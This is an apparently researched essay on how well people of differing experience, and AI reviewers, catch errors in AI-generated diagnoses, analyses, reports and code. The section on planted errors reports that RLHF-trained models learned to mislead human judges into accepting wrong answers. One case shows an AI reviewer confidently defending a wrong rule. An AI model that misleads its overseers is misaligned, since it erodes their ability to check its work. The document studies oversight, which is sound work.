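A reviewer can also fail by rejecting sound work, and experience may make this more likely. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) had 22 doctors judge 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The doctors, four of whom counted as experts, judged the videos with and without an AI system that highlighted suspicious areas.

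When experts changed a decision after correct AI advice, they were more likely than the other doctors to switch from a right answer to a wrong one (5 of 21 changes, compared with 6 of 76). The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it is based on only eleven bad switches, five of them by a group of four experts. Roser and colleagues suggest that the experts may have preferred their own judgement to the AI's.

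The experts were also no better than the other doctors at resisting wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, the experts gave up the right answer in 5 of the 18 cases they had judged correctly alone (28 percent), and the other doctors did so in 15 of 52 (29 percent).

This study is the best evidence against a steady benefit from experience, but it is less relevant to junior reviewers than it first seems. The "non-experts" had practised for ten years on average and assessed about 60 cases of Barrett's oesophagus a year, compared with 15 years and about 71 cases for the experts. The study therefore compares experienced doctors with somewhat more experienced ones, and the benefit of experience may well have levelled off by then.

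As AI improves, people lose more by ignoring its good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 74 percent on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76 percent with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians with access missed most of the model's advantage.

Rein and colleagues published *GPQA* (2023), a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, partly to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the subject answered 65 percent correctly. Skilled people from other fields scored 34 percent, although they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Guessing would have given them 25 percent. GPT-4 scored 39 percent at the time, and the best models now score above 90 percent.

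The gap between experts and outsiders still shows that general ability and a search engine are a poor substitute for knowing the subject. But the experts are no longer the obvious people to check the answers. Suppose an expert who is right 65 percent of the time reviews a model that is right 90 percent of the time, and rejects any answer that differs from their own. If the two make mistakes independently, the expert will wrongly reject about 32 percent of all answers, when only 10 percent are wrong. Experts can do better by examining the model's reasoning and evidence instead of comparing conclusions.

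### Data analyses and research reports

Reports and analyses are closer to what agents deliver. The example of the shop manager who notices that a sales report doesn't account for the season suggested that business knowledge might make up for a lack of technical skill. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested a closely related idea.

Ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development, with no professional experience in programming or data science, judged eight AI analyses of a television company's sales. They saw a plain-language account of the methods and results but no code. Every task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice, and the three best participants earned a bonus worth 75 percent of the basic pay.

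The participants, who were marketing professionals, caught no flaw consistently, and all of them missed some flaws that could have led to a bad decision. In one task, the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, and most participants didn't object. In another, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. They were better at spotting errors in the AI's output than at spotting omissions. For example, nobody named the variables that the AI should have added to its sales forecast.

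The shop manager example was therefore too optimistic. People may know that holidays affect sales and still not think of it while reading about a statistical method. Layout also mattered. Virk and Liu gave 18 more people new analyses that set out each step separately, and eight of the nine who saw the pricing task in this form noticed that the AI had tried only one price. When the researchers also listed alternative methods beside each step, only four of nine noticed. The alternatives were often too technical for the readers to judge, though they seemed to help on some other tasks.

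The study has no comparison group of data analysts, so it can't show how much more a skilled reviewer would have caught. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowd workers recruited online on the same decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong label, the tutors chose a wrong label 66.0 percent of the time and the crowd workers 75.5 percent. Without an AI suggestion, both groups did better on these questions and did not differ significantly. Tutoring experience gave limited protection against bad advice.

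*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers who should have been well placed to catch errors. They were doctoral students who had published in their own fields, which ranged from control theory to public health. Each student wrote six research questions, AI research tools produced reports on them, and the student picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The researchers hid 143 test claims among the sentences to check, and 120 of these were real sentences altered to make them false, for instance by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them.

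Working alone, the students judged 60.8 percent of the test claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84 percent, because 120 of the claims were false and only 23 were true. The students made 56 mistakes. If the score only distinguishes supported from unsupported claims, at most 23 of these mistakes were rejections of true claims, so the students accepted between 33 and 56 false ones. Specialists in the right field, with a financial reason to be careful, therefore missed between 28 and 47 percent of the false claims.

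The students did much better when they judged findings from AI agents. In three further rounds, increasingly strong agents gave verdicts on the claims with evidence, and the students decided whether to change their own verdicts. The students' accuracy rose to 80.4 percent, then 85.3 and finally 90.9.

In the first of these rounds, the agent was right in 40 cases where the student had been wrong, and the student accepted the correction in 32 of them. In another 23 cases the student had been right and the agent was wrong, and the student kept their answer in 19. Together they did better than either alone; the agent's own accuracy was about 73 percent. But in the 16 cases where both were wrong, the students never found the right answer on their second look at the claim. This suggests that the agents' evidence helped them more than the second look did.

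These students gave in to wrong advice in 4 of 23 cases (17 percent), while even the most experienced mammogram readers misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. One likely reason for the difference is that the students reached their own verdict before seeing the agent's. Another is that the agents gave evidence the students could examine, whereas a suggested grade comes with no evidence to check. AI critics and debates between AI systems might give less skilled people similar help, but Huang and colleagues tested only specialists.

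Their pilot work also suggests that neither seniority nor expertise in the broader field guarantees a good reviewer. Even within language-model research, a specialist in reinforcement learning was slower and made more mistakes when checking a report on retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. People's knowledge also went out of date when they moved to another topic. Professors were often less attuned to fine detail than doctoral students, so the researchers required doctoral students. Huang and colleagues give no figures for these observations. If they hold up, the best reviewer for a technical report may be a junior person who has read this year's papers, and companies can't rely on job titles to find their best reviewers.

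Most of these studies report only how often people were right. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both rates needed for the sensitivity index. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on qualities like factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, with instructions to verify them and not copy them. The researchers had replaced 26 of the AI's scores with ones at least two points off on a five-point scale.

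The raters flagged 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the sound scores, which gives

$$d' = z(0.44) - z(0.10) = -0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13$$

This is well above zero, so the raters could tell good scores from bad ones, but a reviewer with this d' who limited false alarms to 5 percent would catch only about 30 percent of the errors. The raters caught 55 percent of the scores that were four points off, but only 29 percent of those that were two points off. They were also somewhat better at noticing excessive praise (51 percent) than excessive criticism (40 percent).

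Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that a rater could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. This made the test fair to the raters, but it removed the errors for which expertise should matter most. One video, on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, contained an error of this kind that nobody had planted. It placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of division, although copying happens before division begins. All twelve raters accepted the explanation, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. The AI caught the mistake. Nothing in the video contradicted the explanation, so more careful reading would not have helped the raters.

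Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the ones AI systems make on their own. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and had people judge the answers within a few minutes. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. Those models were small by today's standards, and developers now train coding models heavily on whether the code passes tests, which rewards persuasiveness less. Market analyses and strategy reports have no such test, so training for that kind of work still depends more on approval.

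### Code

The worry about junior reviewers is mostly about software, but the software experiments closest to the question measure something else. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, had an almost ideal set-up for testing who catches faults. They recruited 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations, with seven years' experience on average, and planted faults in four Python files for them to review. But because they wanted to know what people look at, they told the participants that nobody would assess their performance, and they didn't count who found the faults.

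In one experiment, engineers looked at code written entirely by human programmers, parts of which were labelled as AI-generated. They looked at the labelled parts for longer, up to 60 percent longer where the code was complex, but their eye movements did not show that they read it more closely. It is unknown whether the extra time helped them find more faults.

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) studied 111 students and 14 professionals. Participants chose between two fixes for a security flaw, four times. Both fixes came from AI models and passed the relevant tests, so the experiment measured preference, not whether people caught a bad fix. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two. Participants tended to switch to the fix labeled as human-written, and some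 admitted to the bias.

Senior reviewers may be just as prone as junior ones to judging code by its author. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), reviewers rated the same code as lower in quality and less secure when they believed a junior developer had written it. The size of this bias did not differ significantly between junior and senior reviewers. Telling reviewers the author had used AI did not affect their ratings.

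There is good evidence that beginners can fix a fault once they know it exists. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues studied 917 students in an introductory programming course (*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, 2026). The students described a task in words, and an AI model wrote the code. If the code was correct, the system had the model add a small bug, such as a loop that ran one step too far. The students could run the code and see which test failed. Among students whose first faulty code contained a planted bug and who edited it themselves, 92 percent got it working before asking the AI for anything else. The typical repair changed four characters.

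This supports Leike's point that dealing with a reported bug is much easier than finding one, but it doesn't show how many of the students would have found the bug without a failing test. A company that wants juniors to review agents' code could conclude that good tests matter at least as much as experience. However, someone has to think of the tests, as the Cloudflare case showed.

A small debugging experiment hints that experience changes how people use AI help. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), novices solved clearly more problems with an AI model than without it, while experienced programmers did somewhat better without it. Yet people with long experience of Eiffel, the programming language used, seemed to benefit most from the AI, perhaps because they could tell its good suggestions from bad ones. The researchers considered their data too coarse for firm conclusions.

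As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that has junior and senior developers review the same agent-written changes and counts the faults each group finds. Estimates of the experience gap in this work, which is central to the debate, are therefore guesses based on other fields.

### The junior reviewer

Six of the experiments allow a rough comparison. The table gives the percentage of cases that people got right when the AI was wrong. For the aneurysm study, it instead gives the percentage of the program's false findings that readers dismissed with certainty. The Barrett's figures come from adding up the published counts of decisions.

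| Study | Task | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leroy and colleagues | Autism diagnosis | 0 | 66.7 |
| Kim and colleagues | Brain aneurysms | 23.3 | 63.3 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammograms | 19.8 | 45.5 |
| Rainey and colleagues | Fractures | 49.4 | 64.3 |
| *AI Knows Best?* | Tutoring decisions | 24.5 | 34.0 |
| Roser and colleagues | Barrett's oesophagus | 36.6 | 33.3 |

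Excluding the autism study, which had only ten decisions, the more experienced group scored about 10 to 40 points higher in four studies. It had no advantage in the fifth, where the less experienced group had ten years of practice. Not all of the gap comes from resisting the AI. On the examinations that the AI got wrong, Rainey's radiographers were already 9.6 points ahead of the students before they saw its output.

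If these numbers held for agents' work, a company that replaced a junior reviewer with a very senior one might stop twice as many errors and still let half of them through. That supports a modest version of the skill claim, that skill makes a real difference to checking but a senior person's approval doesn't prove the work is sound. Juniors are more useful than the table suggests, because it covers only the cases in which the AI was wrong. When the AI is usually right, a junior who follows it will usually be right too, but will add little as a check.

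The frequent errors in these experiments probably made reviewers look better at catching them than they would be in ordinary work. Wrong suggestions made up 30 percent of the main set in the mammography study and 43 percent of the examinations in the fracture study. People become wary when they keep seeing errors. During the fracture study, average trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 among both students and radiographers. Someone who approves the work of an agent that is right 98 percent of the time sees few errors to keep them wary.

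When errors are that rare, most flags are also false alarms. At the rates Dong and colleagues measured, a check of 1,000 items with 20 faulty ones would catch about 9 of them and raise 98 false alarms. A junior whose flags are wrong eleven times out of twelve will soon hesitate to raise another, especially if it means contradicting a senior colleague or confident-sounding AI output.

The AI systems in these studies are very different from current agents. Some were image classifiers, and the mammography "AI" was just a list of grades prepared by the researchers. Virk and Liu used a Llama model from 2024. Even in the most realistic study, Huang and colleagues had people check reports one sentence at a time, which doesn't test whether they would notice that a report had answered the wrong question. Outside medicine, the less experienced participants were mostly students or crowd workers. A first-year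 employee knows the company's systems better than these participants do, and also has a manager waiting for them to approve the work.

These experiments give weaker support to the claim about future supply, because they compare people who already differ in experience and did not randomly assign that experience. The experienced radiologists may resist wrong suggestions because they have read thousands of scans, because they learned to read scans before AI arrived, or because less able colleagues left the profession. Only the first explanation implies that a company will end up with worse reviewers if it gives the routine work to agents.

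A direct test with software developers need not be large. If juniors and seniors differed as much as the least and most experienced mammogram readers, about 50 independent judgements of faulty changes from each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 percent significance level. A real study would need more judgements, because several by the same person are not independent, but a single large software company could run it. Most of the effort would go into preparing the material. The researchers would need agent-written changes that take an hour to read, in a codebase the juniors know, with faults that the researchers have confirmed beforehand and that no test reveals.

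## Tests of AI reviewers as a substitute for skilled people

The reviewers in those experiments were all people. Many software teams now have a second AI system check an agent's work before anyone approves it. If these AI reviewers are good enough, or if they can help a novice check as well as an expert, a shortage of skilled people matters much less.

### What a code-review agent catches

The best test so far uses bugs from real projects. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could both write and review a company's code with almost no human supervision. They built a benchmark of 1,000 review tasks from the history of 98 open-source projects. Developers on these projects propose each change as a "pull request", and other people review it before merging it into the main code.

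Half of the tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer pointed out and the developer fixed before the merge. The other half contain a bug that people found only after the merge. The researchers located these by tracing the lines repaired in the eventual fix back to the change that introduced the bug. The agent receives the project as it stood at the time, without its later history, and nobody tells it there is a bug. It gets credit if one of its five top-ranked comments identifies the known bug.

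The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6 percent of the bugs that people had found before the merge and 64.2 percent of those found afterwards, an average of 71.9 percent. Each review took about ten minutes and cost about three dollars. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 47.7 percent. The newest model in the test dates from July, so current ones probably do better.

By the same count, people caught 50 percent, because the researchers chose half of the bugs from those reviewers had caught and half from those they had missed. The figure therefore doesn't measure reviewers' skill. People and the best agent together would have caught 82.1 percent, which is all of the first half plus 64.2 percent of the second. But that figure combines the agent's results with old reviews by people who had no agent to rely on, and reviewers who have just seen a clean report from an agent may look less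 carefully. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to report more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved them no time.

The benchmark also can't measure a false-alarm rate, because a comment that matches no known bug may still be right. Without that rate, researchers can't calculate a sensitivity index for the agents.

Agents did much worse on 800 further tasks from two very large code repositories at one company, where detection fell by up to 25.5 percent. In the open-source tasks, 46.1 percent of the bugs were visible in the changed lines themselves. In the company's code only 22.8 percent were, and finding the rest required knowledge of the project, a look at other files or a test run. But this difference explains only about a fifth of the drop. The researchers suggest that the company's code also demands domain knowledge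 that was missing from the models' training data. The agents may also have had an unfair advantage on the open-source projects, because that code could have been in their training data.

Across six leading models, AI reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6 percent of runs but diagnosed the bug in only 56.2 percent. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what a condition was meant to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved it.

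### Why two checkers can miss the same error

An obvious remedy is to add another checker. Suppose that two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, the second also misses 20 percent of the errors that got past the first, so together they miss

$$0.20 \times 0.20 = 0.04$$

or 4 percent. But suppose that 15 of every 100 errors break an unwritten company rule that neither checker knows. Both miss all 15, and each misses 5 of the other 85. Each checker still misses 20 percent overall. Even if their misses among the other 85 errors are independent, they will both miss about 85 × (5/85)² ≈ 0.3 of them. Together they miss 15.3 percent of all errors, nearly four times as many as the simple multiplication suggests. A third checker who doesn't know the rule either would only bring this down to 15.0 percent.

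In the benchmark of real bugs, people's and agents' misses were fairly close to independent. People missed 50 percent of the bugs and the best agent missed 28.1 percent. If these misses were independent, 14 percent of the bugs would have been missed by both, compared with the actual 17.9 percent.

In one test, two AI reviewers found more of the same errors than chance would predict. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. In a fresh session, the same model found 56 of them. GPT-5.4, from a different developer, found 64. If their results had been statistically independent, the two models would have had about 24 finds in common. They had 35, and together they missed 65 errors.

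The mixed pair still covered 56.7 percent of the errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Song also could not verify the records of the Claude reviews against the model's raw output. In the benchmark of real bugs, pooling reviews from three different models worked no better than pooling three from the same model.

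As models improve, AI reviewers may become more likely to share the errors of the models they check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that using different model families lowers the correlation but doesn't eliminate shared errors. When both models accept a false claim, the people relying on them see no disagreement to alert them.

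However, *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that, on multiple-choice knowledge questions, a model from another family checked answers as well as a much stronger one, even though it was similar in size to the model that gave them. Such questions come with a short list of possible answers, and a stronger checker did help on open-ended factual questions.

### Agents' own bugs and plausible patches

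The cheapest second check is to have an agent review its own work. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, gave eleven models 212 tasks from open-source projects. For each task, a developer had already made the requested change and other people had accepted it, but it contained a defect that someone repaired, typically about three months later. The researchers ran the agents' code against tests for the original task and against hidden tests taken from the repair.

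On average, the agents completed 60.7 percent of the tasks, but only 14.8 percent without the later defect. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 24.5 percent without it. When told what the defect was, five of the models repaired it 91.2 percent of the time. The difficulty was noticing the defect, as it was for the beginners who could easily repair a bug once a test had failed.

One task involved a Python generator, which produces its values only once. The requested change made the program read the values twice, so the second read returned nothing. All eleven models left out the one extra line that would have prevented this.

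Asking the agents to review their finished work made them more likely to complete the task while avoiding the later defect, but less likely to complete it overall. Opus 5's rate of doing both rose to 35.9 percent, but its overall completion rate fell from 77.8 to 68.4 percent because some of its repairs broke the original task. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of doing both rose from 18.4 to 24.1 percent, while its overall completion rate fell from 84.4 to 69.8 percent. These results don't show that agents are worse than people at foreseeing defects, because the original developer and the reviewers had also missed every defect in the set.

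A separate AI reviewer might do better. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 agent-written patches to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a recheck of every label showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the code, run it and write their own tests.

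At its low effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67 percent of the wrong patches, and at high effort 45 percent. It rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches at both settings. Its sensitivity index therefore rose from about 1.13 to

$$d' = z(0.545) - z(0.057) = 0.11 + 1.58 = 1.69$$

so the extra effort made it better at telling wrong patches from correct ones, and not just more suspicious. With only 35 correct patches these values are rough. Nearly all of the gain came between low and medium effort. Two smaller Claude models also accepted about half of the wrong patches at high effort.

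These results may be too harsh on the reviewers. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the written request may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so some of the apparent misses may have been reasonable approvals. (Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses this kind of AI review.)

The experiment also shows why results on public code may not carry over to private code. Given only the description of a problem, Opus 5.5 could reproduce 67 percent of the changed lines in Django's official fixes, excluding lines that appeared in the description. Remembering the fixes didn't obviously help its reviews. It accepted 71 percent of the wrong patches when its review drew on memory of the official fix and 46 percent when it didn't, possibly because the remembered cases were harder.

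AI reviewers from different developers differ in strictness, which can look like a difference in skill. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed one another's code, half of which rested on a wrong assumption. Seven of them, including four Claude models, accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong implementations. Three OpenAI models were stricter but rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. No model's rejection rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for wrong code than for correct code, so replacing a lenient reviewer with a strict one would mostly have increased rejections of both.

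AI reviewers do far better when the task is small and fully described. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 300 short programs and accepted none of the 157 faulty ones, but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones.

Zietsman (2026) ran three small experiments, which suggest that Claude finds textbook mistakes more reliably than bugs that only someone who knew an industry's conventions would recognise. Each experiment used five functions with one planted bug apiece. Claude found all five textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every attempt. But it never noticed that one function estimated interest rates between two dates in a way that bond markets don't use.

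The last experiment used AI reviewers from several developers. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini found the mistake in all five attempts. The other three reviewers, including Claude, never did, and Claude defended the swapped values as the official rule in its reviews. A medical function allowed a code for the external cause of an injury to be the main diagnosis, which the coding guidelines forbid. None of the four reviewers found this mistake in their combined 20 attempts.

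Zietsman had also written executable specifications, which are examples of required behaviour that a computer can run as tests, and these caught every bug. The comparison with the AI reviewers is unfair, because Zietsman wrote the specifications already knowing where the bugs were. An accident in the second experiment is more informative. The code's comments originally stated the industry conventions, so the AI reviewer could compare the code with them. Zietsman had to remove the comments to test whether the reviewer knew the conventions itself.

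### AI reviews of scientific papers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The scientists worked in the same subfields as the papers and spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms by human reviewers and three AI models.

Raters judged 60.0 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2 percent for the best human reviewer of each paper. The AI models could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have raised their average. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often than the best human reviewer's (86.2 percent against 92.3 percent), but its correct criticisms tended to be more significant.

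About a quarter of the AI models' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made, and 82 percent of these were correct. Many came from laborious work that people skip. In a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the published code and found that readers couldn't tell which version of the method the researchers had run. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed and admitted to rarely reading papers' code because it takes so long.

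In other cases, it took an expert to see that a criticism was misplaced. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper didn't give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. This was true, but the expert explained that CERN keeps this material internal and doesn't expect authors to publish it. An editor from another field would probably have found the objection convincing. The weakness the scientists described most often, in 54 of 260 comments, was that AI reviewers didn't know a field's norms.

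Other mistakes took less expertise to catch. One of Claude Opus 4.5's criticisms was that a study of air pollution hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper included an equation and several lines about the correction. A patient reader could have found the passage, but only a reader who understood the equation would have known that it answered the criticism.

The AI reviewers also made the same criticisms as one another more often than people did. When the researchers paired criticisms of the same paper by two different AI models, 21 percent of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3 percent of pairs from two human reviewers. Together, the three models raised only 46 percent of the points that human reviewers made. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

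### Help for less skilled checkers

AI might also help people check work that they couldn't check alone. Bowman et al. (2022) found that people who could question an unreliable AI assistant answered difficult questions better than the assistant alone or people without it. Khan et al. (2024) had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a text that the judge couldn't read, and the debates helped less capable judges choose correctly. McAleese et al. (2024) trained a model to criticise code and found that people working with it reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did alone.

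More recent studies of debate are mildly encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between AI systems than after talking to a single AI adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested non-experts on little-known scientific and technological developments. The participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

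Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate, while a single adviser arguing for one answer made no significant difference. Guessing would have given 50 percent, and participants started below that partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. The percentages correspond to 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people, too few to show that 57.6 percent is clearly better than guessing. Debate corrected some misconceptions, but it didn't give novices anything like an expert's judgement. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent.

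An explanation from the model that did the work seems to help less. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates whether a model's answers to competition-style mathematics problems were right. The students judged 83.6 percent correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9 percent when they also saw the model's reasoning. With about 150 judgements of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the reasoning helped.

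Zhu and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to give explanations that were less useful for spotting wrong answers, though AI raters judged how useful they were. Rewriting the explanations in a clearer style didn't reliably help, but adding new information did, such as disagreements with other attempts at the same mathematics problem or a stronger model's verdict on each factual claim.

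AI can also help people when it points them to evidence for a specific question. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied an assistant for checking debt cases that a court may decide without hearing from the debtor. The assistant directed reviewers to the passages relevant to requirements such as the date of the last payment. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they spent over 25 percent less time on each requirement. The doctoral students in Huang and colleagues' study gained much more from agents' evidence, but they were already specialists.

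### What people still need to know

Someone has to know the rules that the work should follow, including the unwritten ones. An AI reviewer, like an expert's tests, can apply a written rule to thousands of changes. But people still have to notice when a rule is missing or out of date, and when a correct criticism doesn't matter in their field.

Companies need to know how well an AI reviewer checks their own work. Yang and colleagues recommend that they build a benchmark from their past bugs. Building one requires people who still get enough practice to diagnose those bugs.

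Suppose a company receives 1,000 patches, of which 167 are wrong, roughly the share Shen and colleagues report for Django patches that pass the usual tests. With Opus 5.5's results at high effort, the AI reviewer would reject about 91 wrong patches and 48 correct ones. A person who reads only the rejected patches would have to recognise that about a third of them are correct, and would never see the 76 wrong patches that the reviewer accepted. To learn about those, the company would need someone to check a sample of the accepted patches. About 9% of the accepted patches would be wrong, and the person checking them would need to be good at finding errors that both the tests and the AI reviewer had missed.

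## Reports from workplaces where agents write the code

At most companies, developers still check the code that agents write. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, and 82 percent said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. In a survey of 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, 89.8 percent said they regularly verify AI-generated code (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*).

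Records of what people did are less reassuring than the surveys. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written pull requests received no review. When people did get involved, they were often steering the agent rather than independently reviewing its work. The surveys may still be accurate, since they covered different projects, but "manually review" can describe a very light check. In the LeadDev survey, 58 percent said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly check that it runs and passes the tests. Only 18 percent said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system and how much would break if it failed.

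Some of this is a shortage of time rather than skill. Even an expert will miss things when given ten minutes to review a change that takes an hour to understand. Half of the respondents said developers open at least 25 percent more pull requests than before they adopted AI tools, and 67 percent said pull requests have become larger.

Few of these companies could tell whether their reviews work. Only 22 percent of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that reach production, while 30 percent said it tracks how many tokens its AI tools use. Reviewers can't report the errors they missed, and their confidence is a poor guide to how many they missed. The doctoral students in Huang and colleagues' study, for example, did poorly alone even on the reports they felt most confident about checking. Surveys of reviewers are more useful for learning how they work and what knowledge they feel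 they lack.

### Reviewing what the author doesn't understand

The most detailed account is *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 developers there. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft.

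Seventy-one percent of the developers who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. The interviewees gave two explanations. Some trusted AI tools to clear up small defects, which left them free to think about the design. Others had so many changes to review that they could no longer read them line by line. Both groups would agree with the survey statement, but the second group may be leaving details unchecked.

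Judging design and intent takes knowledge of the product. One interviewee described an AI change that fixed the reported problem but introduced a fault in how people view their mail "like 99% of the time". The team noticed the fault only after merging the change. Interviewees said such changes can pass the tests and fix the local problem, and that it takes expertise in the area to see what they will damage elsewhere. The AI reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested had similar trouble with private company code.

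Reviewers used to read a change more quickly if its author was experienced and usually wrote working code. Now they often don't know how closely the author looked at the agent's output, and one interviewee said every pull request needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's. Asking the author doesn't always help. In the survey, 24 percent of respondents said that at least half the time, authors can't explain or justify a change.

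Reviewing a change is more like doing the work when the author has simply forwarded an agent's code, because the reviewer may be the first person to try to understand it. When the author understands the change, the reviewer provides a second opinion and can ask why the author rejected an obvious alternative. Some interviewees said they now spend more time working out what a change was supposed to achieve.

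Not everything has become worse. The table shows how often respondents encountered various problems compared with before AI-assisted coding. The remaining respondents reported no change.

| Problem in review | More often now (%) | Less often now (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49 | 26 |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47 | 19 |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40 | 26 |
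| The author should have caught the problem | 35 | 28 |
| The same kinds of mistakes appeared across changes | 24 | 32 |
| The description lacked needed context | 20 | 47 |

The difference for problems that the author should have caught is not statistically significant. Descriptions have clearly improved, perhaps because AI tools now write many of them. But interviewees complained that the AI-written ones often leave out why the author made the change. Interviewees also reported seeing more repeated mistakes, while survey respondents reported fewer. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy review loads and old code, which AI handles less well, may explain part of the disagreement.

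The figures on subtly incorrect code are hard to interpret. Reviewers may encounter more of it because agents make more subtle mistakes, because there is more code, or because AI tools help them notice mistakes they would once have missed. To distinguish these explanations, the company would have to count the mistakes in a sample of changes and compare them with the ones reviewers caught.

### AI review and the workload

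In the same survey, 82 percent of all respondents had personally used AI to review code. Of those asked about its effects, 78 percent thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68 percent thought it had made them faster.

Yet people who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't. Overloaded reviewers have more reason to try the tools, so this doesn't show that the tools waste time. One interviewee had built a review agent after realising that reviews could otherwise fill the whole working day, and might have been even further behind without it. But the result counts against the idea that a company can solve its review problem just by giving everyone an AI reviewer.

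AI reviewers' comments also need checking. Among respondents who described how they handle these comments, 89 percent said they check whether the comments are valid or relevant. One interviewee had seen code authors introduce new problems by following AI comments that sounded sensible but made no sense. Fifty-four percent of respondents said that AI comments miss important issues at least half the time. The LeadDev respondents seem more careful about false alarms than about misses. Of these respondents, 74 percent always or usually have a person verify what an AI review tool flags, but this won't reveal faults the tool missed.

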